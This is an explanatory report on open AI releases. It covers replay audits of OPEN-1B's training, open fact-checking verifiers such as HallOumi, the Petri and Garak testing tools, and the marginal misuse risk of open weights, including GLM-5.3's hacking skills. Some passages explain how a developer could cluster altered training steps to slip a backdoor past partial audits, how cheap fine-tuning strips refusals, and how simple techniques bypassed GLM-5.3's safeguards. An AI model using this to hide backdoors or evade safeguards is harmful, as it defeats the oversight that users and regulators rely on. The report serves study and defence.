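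Much of the overhead comes from letting people use different kinds of hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that making a calculation repeatable on the same hardware slows training by only 1.6% to 8.2%, in tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s. But the auditor would then need the same chips, probably in the same arrangement, which a government or large university could manage but a volunteer with a laptop could not. Repeatability is also harder to achieve with larger models, because developers often split each layer across several GPUs, and the existing ways of making those GPUs add numbers in a fixed order waste 64% to 89% of the bandwidth between them.

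Gensyn also controls the software used to check its model. It released the training code, but Donaghy and colleagues call the RepOps library "proprietary". An auditor who can't freely inspect RepOps would be relying on Gensyn's software to check Gensyn's model, which weakens a project meant to replace trust with proof. Publishing RepOps under an open licence would fix most of this problem. Another company could also write its own version from the rules in the paper and see whether it gets the same hashes.

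### What a partial audit catches

OPEN-1B's training took 80,957 steps. If Gensyn had secretly added text in one of them, volunteers who replayed a random 10% of the steps, or about 8,100, would have a 10% chance of catching it. Replaying the other steps would not reveal the change, because every later step starts from the altered weights and is computed correctly from them.

Their chances improve if the developer alters more steps. If auditors replay a share *p* of the steps and the developer has altered *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is approximately:

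1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For ten altered steps and a 10% audit, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The table gives the chances for other cases.

| Share of steps replayed | 1 altered step | 10 altered steps | 30 altered steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that auditors pick each step at random, but Gensyn published checkpoints only for every hundredth step. An auditor checking step 12,350 apparently has to replay training from step 12,300. Picking whole blocks of 100 steps would be more efficient. But a developer who knew auditors were doing this could put all ten altered steps in one block, and an audit of 10% of the blocks would then catch them only 10% of the time.

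A developer might need only a few training steps to plant a backdoor. A typical step of OPEN-1B's training used 1,152 windows of text, so in principle all the poisoned text could fit into one step. However, models tend to forget what they see only once, as the OLMo experiments with invented facts showed, so the developer would probably have to repeat the poisoned text or add it near the end of training. Auditors should therefore always replay the last few hundred steps and a sample of the rest.

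Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses, lets auditing take much less computation. The developer's own machines record a fingerprint of the weights at every update and replay about 1% of the steps during training. In tests on models with up to 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer. The system caught nearly all attempts to add, remove or swap data on the scale that earlier research had found necessary for effective poisoning.

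But the tests spread the altered data evenly over the run, so it affected many steps. If a developer altered only ten steps, replaying 1% of the run would catch it about 10% of the time, by the arithmetic above. The fast version of the system also depends on a deliberately scrambled program that signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge the program's behaviour or take it apart, but it runs on the developer's own computers, and a developer that wants to cheat has good reason to try. OPEN-1B's hashes don't require this assumption, because auditors replay the steps themselves.

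### Knowing the data without knowing that it is safe

If auditors replayed every step of OPEN-1B's training and every hash matched, they would know that Gensyn had trained the model on the declared text and nothing else, but not whether that text was harmless. The text comes from a mixture of 332 million documents, and about two-thirds of its tokens come from web pages in a single public collection. Gensyn mostly relied on the filters that the makers of its four source collections had already applied. If somebody had put a poisoned page on the web before one of those collections was made, the page could be part of the declared data. The model would then learn from it in both the original training and the replay, so the hashes would still match.

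Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit "does not eliminate biases". They add that it lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present", which goes too far. An auditor would know which text the model was trained on, but nobody can reliably work out from the text what a model has learned. The problem is worse if another model wrote some of the text, because the model being trained can pick up the other model's traits. For example, an audit of Nemotron 3 Ultra would not reveal which traits the model had picked up from Qwen's court summaries.

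An audit would still help when something goes wrong. If users found a backdoor in an audited model, investigators would know that the cause was somewhere in the published data or code. With an unaudited fully open model, they might search for months without knowing whether the developer had published the cause.

A developer can also influence a model through the order of the data, even if every document is harmless. Zingg and colleagues suggest that developers first publish a hash of their dataset and then let a public source of random numbers choose which documents to use and in what order. They add that this isn't enough alone, because users can't confirm that the developer used the chosen documents. Replaying training steps would provide that check. Gensyn picked its own starting number, although trying each alternative on the full model would have taken about a month.

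OPEN-1B's audit also covers only pretraining. Most people use models that have also gone through post-training, where a dishonest developer could add a backdoor instead. Reinforcement learning would be especially hard to replay, because the model writes its own practice answers and an auditor would have to reproduce those too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also leave reinforcement learning out of their first design, along with mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's.

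Being able to check how a model was trained matters for governments that want to approve models before release. A regulator can easily compare file hashes to confirm that a developer has published the same weights it submitted for testing. Confirming where the weights came from is much harder. Zingg and colleagues warn that a regulator could inspect a model's weights, data and code, then approve it partly because of data that the developer never used. Replaying the training would prevent that mistake, but people might still take official approval to mean that the data was safe.

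## How an open verifier works and how far it can be trusted

A verifier checks a model's individual answers. A user could not learn whether the latest answer is right from even a complete audit of the model's training. HallOumi, which Oumi released in April 2025, is a useful example because Oumi published enough about it for outsiders to find its weaknesses.

### One claim through HallOumi

AIwire's *Oumi Takes Aim at LLM Hallucinations, One Sentence at a Time* (2025) describes a demonstration that used several pages about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. A language model had wrongly stated that the law applied only to businesses and not to non-profits. HallOumi checks an answer like this as follows:

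1. Software splits the source document and the answer into numbered sentences and gives them to HallOumi, along with the user's original question.
2. HallOumi takes each sentence of the answer in turn, breaks it into smaller claims where necessary, and compares them with the document.
3. For each sentence it produces a verdict (supported or unsupported), a confidence score, the numbers of the relevant sentences in the document, and a short explanation.

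In the demonstration, HallOumi rejected the claim about non-profits with 98% confidence and cited line 32, which states that the law also covers non-profits and government agencies. A reader could check this by reading one line instead of several pages.

The confidence score lets users choose how cautious to be. Users who treat every doubtful sentence as unsupported catch more errors but get more false alarms than those who act only on high-confidence verdicts.

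"Supported" means only that the document backs the claim. Oumi (2025) designed HallOumi to make no assumptions beyond the document, so it should flag a true sentence that the document doesn't support and accept a false one that repeats the document's mistake. In another demonstration for AIwire, HallOumi flagged sentences in which a DeepSeek model praised China's response to COVID-19, because the praise wasn't in the Wikipedia excerpt the model was supposed to use. If the source had been a government press release containing the same praise, HallOumi should have accepted the sentences.

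The explanations can also mislead, since the same model writes them. Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, told VentureBeat in *AI lie detector* that when HallOumi flags a sentence, even the company's linguists at first think it looks correct, then see the subtle error when they read the explanation. HallOumi may be noticing things people miss, but a fluent explanation could also persuade a reader to accept a mistaken flag. Readers can guard against this by comparing the claim with the cited sentences.

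Oumi also released HallOumi-8B-classifier, which takes the document and a single claim and returns a verdict with a score, but no citations or explanation. Oumi notes that users must run it once for each claim, but it still needs much less computing power than the full version. This suits a researcher who wants to measure thousands of answers. An editor deciding whether to cut a particular sentence would be better off with the full version.

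### Oumi's own test

Oumi thought most public tests for verifiers were unreliable, because many examples made no sense out of context and others had the wrong labels. It built its own test of 2,089 prompts, each with a document, an answer and a label. The labels came from Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest model, with some human involvement. A linguist later labelled a sample of 760 claims and agreed with the test's labels on 94.5% of them.

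Oumi reported two measures:

- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of two shares: the supported claims that the verifier accepts and the unsupported claims that it rejects. A verifier that accepts everything scores 50%, as does one that guesses at random.
- **Macro F1** combines precision and recall. For the label "unsupported", precision is the share of rejected claims that really are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported claims that the verifier rejects. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "supported" and "unsupported".

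Both measures give supported and unsupported claims equal weight as groups, so a verifier can't score well by approving everything when most claims are supported.

| Model | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HallOumi-8B | 77.2% | 74.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 69.6% | 67.3% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 65.9% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61.6% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.2% | 52.9% |

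HallOumi has 8 billion parameters and DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion, so this was an impressive result for a small specialised model. But newer models have long since replaced all the other models in the table, and the scores don't measure how HallOumi compares with the chatbots of late 2026.

HallOumi may also have had an advantage because Oumi trained it partly on data from Llama 3.1 405B, which helped label the test. It could have learned that model's patterns of judgement, including its mistakes. The linguist's high rate of agreement suggests the effect was small. Llama 3.1 405B scored only 58.8%, so Oumi must have produced the labels quite differently from the way it prompted the model in the test.

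### Why most flags can be wrong

A verifier that judges three-quarters of sentences correctly can still be wrong about most of the sentences it flags. Suppose a chatbot writes 400 sentences, 20 of them (5%) have no support in the source, and the verifier correctly judges 75% of the supported sentences and 75% of the unsupported ones, which is close to HallOumi's balanced accuracy. It would flag 15 unsupported sentences and 95 supported ones, so 95 of its 110 flags would be wrong.

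- It flags 15 of the 20 unsupported sentences and misses five.
- It accepts 285 of the 380 supported sentences and wrongly flags 95.

The verifier has flagged 110 sentences, and only 15 of them, or about 14%, are really unsupported. There are so many more supported sentences that even a modest error rate produces more false alarms than real finds. In general:

share of flags that are correct = *u* × *c* ÷ (*u* × *c* + (1 − *u*) × *f*)

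Here *u* is the share of sentences that are unsupported, *c* is the share of unsupported sentences that the verifier catches, and *f* is the share of supported sentences that it wrongly flags.

Real verifiers are rarely equally good at both tasks. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) compared HallOumi's classifier with human coders on 100 statements from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of search results. The classifier caught 30 of the 33 unsupported statements but flagged 16 of the 67 supported ones. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tested two commercial models that were more lenient, each catching about 67% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagging about 11% of supported ones. The table applies the formula to these error rates.

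| Share of sentences that are unsupported | Correct flags: 75% right on both kinds | Correct flags: HallOumi classifier | Correct flags: commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 17% | 24% |
| 10% | 25% | 30% | 40% |
| 20% | 43% | 49% | 60% |
| One-third | 60% | 66% | 75% |

The commercial models' flags are more trustworthy, but those models also miss a third of the errors. The classifier's figures are rough because they come from only 100 statements.

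The upper rows are probably more realistic for a good chatbot that summarises a document. Hobbs and Hinson cite a test by the company Vectara in which the newest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% in October 2026. Those rates are for whole summaries, so the share of unsupported sentences should be lower. As chatbots improve, a larger share of a verifier's flags will be false alarms unless the verifier improves too.

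The verifier in the first example would still save work. Someone who checked the 110 flagged sentences would find 15 errors, while someone who checked 110 sentences at random would find five or six. Fewer than 2% of the sentences that the verifier accepted would be unsupported. But someone has to check the flagged sentences, because a company that automatically deleted them all would lose 95 supported sentences along with the 15 unsupported ones.

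Academic conferences already face this problem with invented references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested 13 tools that check whether a cited paper exists and whether its details are right, which is a simpler job than HallOumi's. The tools wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 70.2% of genuine references. The one with the fewest false alarms caught only 21.8% of the bad references. Claude Opus 4.7 did much better, catching 90.6% of bad references and wrongly flagging 15.4% of genuine ones. Yet if 1% of references were bad, only about one in 18 of those it flagged would actually be bad. Such errors are rare in practice, as an audit of the 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, found fabricated references in 53.

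Kim and colleagues conclude that a person must review every flag. They also found that the ranking of the tools changed with the definition of a hallucinated reference. Citing a real paper with the wrong conference is an error, but people disagree about whether it is a hallucination. Claim verifiers have a similar problem with sentences that a document implies but doesn't state.

### Tests by other people

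In *FECT*, Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models, including both versions of HallOumi, on claims about customer-service calls. They work at Cresta, which sells software for analysing such calls. The test has 410 synthetic conversations, each with one claim, and people judged 65 of the claims to be false. The F1 scores measure only how well a model finds false claims, so they are not directly comparable with Oumi's.

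HallOumi scored 0.60 and its classifier 0.43, while a verifier that flagged every claim would have scored 0.27. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which HallOumi had beaten in Oumi's test, scored about 0.70 with a simple prompt, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.83. Shin and colleagues still considered HallOumi's result good for a model of its size, since it matched GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini.

The reversal is probably due in part to Cresta's claims requiring interpretation. One claim is that a customer "chose the plan for specific dentist coverage". In the conversation, the customer mentions wanting a particular dentist and then asks to change plans, but never gives a reason for the change. Cresta's annotators accept the inference, but a verifier trained to make no assumptions may well reject it. The result shows only that Oumi's ranking doesn't hold for every kind of text, and HallOumi may still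 be good at checking a summary of a contract.

Agnoli and colleagues also found HallOumi strict. Its classifier agreed with the human coders on 81 of the 100 statements, and in 16 of the 19 disagreements it rejected a statement that the coders accepted. The team had compressed the model to fit it onto a consumer graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory, and this may have reduced its accuracy somewhat.

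Other small open verifiers have also had mixed results. *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) tested Lynx-8B on seven collections of documents and claims. The verifier's macro F1 was 98% on questions about COVID-19 research, 74% on financial questions and 60% on RAGTruth, a collection of chatbot answers. The average was 77%, similar to HallOumi's score on Oumi's test. A hospital or bank that relied on that average could badly misjudge how well the verifier would work on its own documents.

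MiniCheck, an older family of verifiers whose training data Oumi reused for HallOumi, did poorly at checking scientific peer reviews. *PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a system that splits a reviewer's comment into claims and checks them against the paper under review. The system scored 63.0 with the commercial model Jev and 54.0 with the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. MiniCheck scored higher, at 59.5, when it judged the whole comment at once, so splitting text into claims does not always help.

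The most worrying results come from medicine. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether verifiers could check a statement about a patient's X-ray against both the radiologist's report and a cited passage from a reference work. One test compared pairs of examples about the same patient in which the citation supported only one of the statements. Seven publicly available verifiers scored the supported statement higher in 50% to 69% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Most of them also accepted AI-written statements that agreed with the patient's report but had an irrelevant citation.

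The researchers trained verifiers for this task on about 27,000 automatically generated examples, and these verifiers got at least 99% of the pairs right. The researchers made the test pairs the same way as the training examples, which probably helped. But the verifiers also did well on statements by other AI systems that cited articles not seen in training. They accepted only 17% of the statements with an irrelevant citation, while general-purpose language models without special training accepted 83%. A hospital therefore has good reason to retrain a verifier for its own work, which it can do only if it has the weights.

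By November 2026, the best checkers still made many mistakes on LLM-AggreFact, the main public test, which contains 29,320 human-labelled claims from 11 datasets. The highest published average balanced accuracy was about 79.5%. The leading systems scored about 60% on one of the datasets and about 90% on another. Some of the errors may be in the labels, a problem Oumi has complained about in public tests generally.

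Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells a fact-checking system, reached the same 79.5% by combining three models. Their system beat two of those models by about two percentage points each, but did not clearly beat the third. Agreement between models was more useful for easy cases. When the two cheaper models both confidently accepted a claim, they were right 98.7% of the time, but they did so for only one claim in five.

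### Measuring many answers at once

An imperfect verifier can give a good estimate of how often a chatbot makes unsupported claims, even though its individual verdicts shouldn't be relied on. The researcher first has people check a sample of claims to measure how often the verifier passes unsupported claims and how often it flags supported ones, then uses those error rates to correct the total.

Agnoli and colleagues did this with HallOumi's classifier for Google's answers to 3,611 health questions. The classifier accepted 47.1% of the 12,175 statements that it could check against a cited page. In the hand-checked sample, it had accepted 76.1% of supported statements and 9.1% of unsupported ones. The corrected share is therefore:

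(47.1 − 9.1) ÷ (76.1 − 9.1) = 38.0 ÷ 67.0 = 56.7%

The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, mostly because people had checked only 100 statements. Having people check more statements would narrow it, but running the classifier on more of Google's answers would hardly help.

The study also found no relationship between how well an answer's citations supported it and how accurate it was by physicians' standards. Google's model may state a correct fact and cite the wrong page for it. A verifier would rightly flag that citation, but a patient might wrongly conclude that the advice was false.

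Oumi had done a similar study for the New York Times. According to the newspaper's report, which the Miami Herald also carried, the study covered 4,326 Google searches and found that 91% of the AI Overviews were accurate in February 2026, up from 85% in October 2025. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) adds that the cited sources supported only 67% of the individual claims in the overviews that Oumi could fully assess.

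This was probably HallOumi's most prominent use, but it did not use the version Oumi had published. Agnoli and colleagues describe the verifier as the same public classifier they used, but Webb, writing for Oumi, says it was HallOumi++, an improved version with extra labels such as "inferred" and "common knowledge". Oumi had not released HallOumi++ by April 2026. Oumi checked HallOumi++ by hand on 25 accurate overviews and reported no false positives and about 3% false negatives. The study averaged three claims per overview, so this check covered only about 75 claims, too few to rule out an error rate of several percent.

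Outsiders can rerun the Northwestern University team's analysis because the team published its data and code and anyone can download the classifier. They can't rerun Oumi's study unless Oumi releases HallOumi++. Oumi calls itself "unconditionally open," but it asked the public to trust a closed verifier on a question of wide public interest.

### What Oumi's openness revealed

Oumi's documents, weights and datasets let outsiders judge HallOumi in ways a closed service would not. A sceptical user can read the test, see that a language model made most of the labels, and relabel the examples. Agnoli and colleagues could measure the classifier's error rate on their own material without asking Oumi's permission.

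The same documents show that HallOumi isn't fully open. On the model card, Oumi says it fine-tuned HallOumi from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and warns that HallOumi may have inherited that model's biases. Meta describes Llama's training data only as "a new mix of publicly available online data", in a model card reproduced in Hugging Face's *Meta Llama 3.1 8B Instruct*. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert complained to Fast Company Middle East that Meta gave "no definition or documentation" of what "publicly available" meant.

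So if HallOumi systematically misjudged claims about some country or illness, the cause could be in data that only Meta has. Someone could reduce this problem by fine-tuning a fully open model such as OLMo 3 on Oumi's examples instead.

HallOumi is barred from commercial use because it was trained on ANLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool language models. Oumi says anyone may retrain HallOumi without ANLI to avoid the restriction, and publishes the recipe. The model card lists 32 hours of training on H100 chips, so a company could afford this, though it would have to test the new version.

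Retraining would not remove every restriction, because Llama's own licence would still apply. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* argues that this licence restricts what people may use the model for and discriminates against some users. Meta also requires anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama 3.1 or its outputs to start the model's name with "Llama". HallOumi's name doesn't, which seems to break the rule unless Meta agreed to an exception.

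Replacing Llama with OLMo 3 would not fully solve this either, because Oumi's training examples include outputs from Llama 3.1 405B. Meta allows people to train other models on such outputs if they credit Llama, but the naming rule still applies. Anyone who wants a verifier free of Meta's terms would have to replace those examples as well as the base model. Oumi lists the datasets, so they would know what to replace.

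### Other open safety tools

HallOumi checks finished text for one kind of fault. Other open tools test a model's behavior before release or screen its conversations after it.

| Tool | Purpose | What its maker released | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect (UK AI Security Institute, 2024) | Running tests on models | Code | The institute, METR, Apollo Research |
| Petri (Anthropic, 2025) | Searching for misbehaviour in long conversations | Code and starting scenarios | Anthropic, the UK institute |
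| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI, 2025) | Classifying content under a written policy | Weights | ROOST and Discord, among its early testers |
| Garak (NVIDIA) | Trying known attacks on a model | Code and attack prompts | Security teams |

Inspect is the closest of these to ordinary open-source software. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a way for the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring it. Other people can read the code and repeat the test on another model. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research can therefore share methods with a government institute and still keep some questions private so that developers can't train on them.

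Petri automates part of a human investigator's job. One model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the tools that the tested model tries to use. A second model, the judge, then reads the conversation and scores it for behaviour such as deception. Anyone can inspect Petri's code, but the auditor and judge may be closed models. The judge's scores also have the same problem as HallOumi's flags. If serious deception is rare, many of the conversations that the judge marks as deceptive may be false positives, so a person has to read them.

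OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a guardrail model that takes its rules as input each time it runs. The owner of an online forum could write a policy on weapons sales, give it to the model with a user's post, and get back a decision and the reasoning behind it. To change the rule, the owner edits the policy instead of retraining the model. OpenAI developed the model with feedback from ROOST, a non-profit that builds open tools for online safety and hosts a community for people who use such models.

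OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard's weights under Apache 2.0, so businesses can use it freely, but kept the training data private. HallOumi's fine-tuning data is public, but commercial use is banned. A forum owner who only wants to remove illegal posts would find OpenAI's terms more useful, while a researcher who wants to know why a guardrail blocks one group's posts more often than another's would learn more from a release like HallOumi.

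Garak sends a model a series of known attacks and checks its replies to see whether any worked. NVIDIA says security teams can use it to look for data leaks, jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in text that the model reads). OECD's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* notes that some of garak's attacks adapt during the test. According to AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security software, 71 people have contributed to the project, which is also licensed under Apache 2.0.

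Outside contributors can add new attacks they discover to Garak, and every other user can then test for them. However, a clean result means only that the attacks in the collection failed. Attackers can also download the collection to see which attacks a developer has probably already blocked.

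## Whether openness adds to misuse

Garak collects known attacks, so a person who downloads it for bad purposes could have found many of them elsewhere. The marginal risk of each part of an open release is the harm people can do with it that they couldn't do already, and this varies a great deal between parts. Open weights have already made some kinds of abuse much easier, while an open training platform or verifier probably adds little risk.

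### How to judge marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method with six steps. Most of them were academics, but the group also included people from Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative, which all publish or promote open models. Here are the steps, with deceptive emails as the example:

1. **Name the threat.** Say who would send the emails, to whom, and with what resources. A lone fraudster and a government agency work differently.
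2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Fraudsters wrote convincing emails long before AI could.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Spam filters catch many such emails, whoever or whatever wrote them.
4. **Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.** Compare them with older tools, web search and closed models, whose safeguards also fail at times.
5. **Ask how easily people can defend against the addition.** They may be able to build better filters, perhaps with the same models.
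6. **State the assumptions and uncertainties.** The answer may depend on how fast models improve.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' work on cyberattacks. An incomplete study may still reach the right conclusion, but it doesn't by itself show that open models have made anything worse. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* found that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with what was available before.

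Kapoor and colleagues also examined two cases and reached opposite results. One was fake sexual images of real people. These existed before open image generators, and a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them with older technology. Open models made the problem considerably worse because people can fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares such a model, others need no skill to use it. The developer of a closed generator can block requests for such images, but many open generators run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can withdraw them. The remaining defences are to take down the specialised models and the images.

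The other case was automated searching for flaws in software. Attackers and defenders had both used tools for this for years, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems. In February 2024, the researchers judged the marginal risk to be low, assuming that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers and that more capable models would not change the balance dramatically.

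The method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't include the benefits of release or the downsides of holding the model back. It also doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. If each new model is compared only with the last one, each release in a long series can look harmless while the total risk grows. A sensible evaluator would also compare a new model with what attackers could do a year or two earlier.

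### What refusals are worth once the weights are public

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone with the weights can remove that training by fine-tuning. Zingg and colleagues cite several studies that found this to be cheap. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a large Chinese model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the previous version in July. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however robust.

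A fair assessment of an open-weight model should therefore measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. That may not be much if the model is weak. Zingg and colleagues point out that a model's initial training limits its abilities and that fine-tuning can't raise them arbitrarily.

### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is the best test so far of the 2024 verdict on hacking. Its developer, Z.ai, also made the model that Hugging Face used to analyse its break-in. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws through practice in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws and came third, behind them, at writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw).

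Z.ai first gave selected security partners access to the model, then published the weights within a few weeks. Baptista and Chen reported that the company had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source programmers should also have advanced tools, instead of depending on a few companies with closed models.

On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, gave Anthropic's assessment. They compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and shared only with trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Vonk reports these results:

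| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Taking full control of open-source programs (100 tasks) | 4% | 6% |

The gaps between the two models are small enough to be chance. GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on the second test, and Anthropic took this as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. But a 4% success rate on 100 tasks is weak evidence of a threshold. An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention.

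Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, but acknowledged that it can also help defenders.

How much the release of GLM-5.3 adds to misuse depends on which model it is compared with. Mythos Preview could do slightly more, but attackers could not get it. They could get GLM-5.2, which was clearly worse, or a safeguarded Claude model, which would probably have refused to help. So the release gave attackers something new, if results from isolated tests carry over to real networks. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this claim, but CAISI had also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber skills twelve days earlier.

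The best closed models may still be well ahead. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint American and British government test in July on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test in the first row of the table. The open-weight Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome on any of them, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. Anthropic's 410 attempts were presumably ten at each of the 41 tasks, so GLM-5.3 managed about five tasks in 41. If both tests counted success in the same way, GLM-5.3 was far better than Kimi K3 and far worse than the best closed models. Defenders who can use those closed models still have the advantage assumed in the 2024 verdict, but a volunteer who maintains a small program and has no access to them may not.

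### The replies to Anthropic

Some of the replies were about the benefits of open models. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts Amodei's caution with the view of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models. It also reports that Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper in favour of holding some models back, said the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Preventing that concentration may be a good reason to accept some added risk, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

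Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, disputed the risk. On 6 October he noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, he thought this weakened the case for banning open models, which Amodei says he doesn't want either. The lack of attributed attacks is reasonable evidence against an immediate disaster. But a month is short, and running a downloaded model leaves no record with its developer, so investigators may never find out which model an attacker used.

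By the end of the month Lambert was less sure. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he looked back on what people were calling "Black October", a run of announcements of critical software flaws, and saw it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also mentioned a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but cautioned that thieves have robbed that industry for years.

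Black October is hard to interpret. Defenders also announce flaws when they find and fix them, so a surge of announcements may partly be good news, and Lambert took reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system was working. A rise in flaws found with AI also doesn't have to come from open models, since defenders found 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview, a closed model. The 2024 conclusion that marginal risk was low no longer looks reliable for hacking, but there is still no good measurement of how much open weights have added to actual attacks.

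### Why a faulty model is hard to patch

Suppose Z.ai decided that GLM-5.3 was too easy to misuse and wanted to fix it. Sending out a patch, as a software company would, is unlikely to be enough. Zingg and colleagues explain why:

- **The fix may not work.** Developers can fine-tune the model again or use unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. Both are unreliable, and sometimes the model only hides the fault better. The one sure way to remove a fault is to train a new model from the beginning, which is expensive.
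- **A new fault can appear anyway.** A model composes new text, so it may produce something harmful even if all its training text was harmless.
- **The fix may not arrive.** Open-weight models have no established update system. Many people run them offline and never hear of a new version, and others have fine-tuned their copy, so the fix may not fit or may break what they built.

Model misuse also differs from a software flaw in who is harmed. A flaw in a web browser mostly endangers its users, so they have a reason to update it, and every update leaves attackers with fewer targets. If a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, the victims may never have used the model. The person making the weapon will keep the old version, as Seger and colleagues also expected. Honest users who install the safer version don't stop the attack, because the attacker doesn't need their copies.

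This doesn't apply to every fault. In a prompt injection, the victim is usually the person using the model, who gains from an update just as a browser user does. For such faults, the old argument that openness helps people find and fix problems is still fairly good, if the developer can produce a fix that works.

Zingg and colleagues think openness favours the attacker when a model's own user misuses it. They accept that this may not matter much at the current level of ability, but expect the risk to grow. They also conclude that developers should test a model before release on the assumption that attackers will tamper with it, because mistakes can't be corrected afterwards.

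### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Some people fear that a model could give an untrained person expert help with biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that both models and the internet could provide accurate information about dangerous germs. They cited two studies that found models gave no significant advantage over an internet search. They also suspected that information was not the main obstacle and that laboratory work might be harder.

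*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and other researchers in February 2026, describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from the AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

This is much better evidence than a model's score on an exam, because the trial measured what people managed to do. It suggests that publishing the weights of a similar model would have added little to what novices could do in a laboratory. But a trial of this size can miss a modest benefit, and it doesn't cover trained biologists, who might make better use of a model's help. The models are also more than a year old. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, so people can probably already download models at least as good as those in the trial. The question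 for 2026 is how much more the next models will help.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If safeguards added after training come off so easily, a developer could try to keep the model from learning dangerous things at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and removed text about biology that people could use for good or harm. The filter had two stages:

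1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist. Llama 3.3 70B had compiled the list from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90% of the training documents passed and needed no further check.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those that were too close to the subject.

The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, about 8.4% of those in the main phase of training. This was crude, since much of the deleted text was presumably harmless biology. The complete filter took about a day and a half to run on 80 NVIDIA H100 chips, and the classifier used only 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

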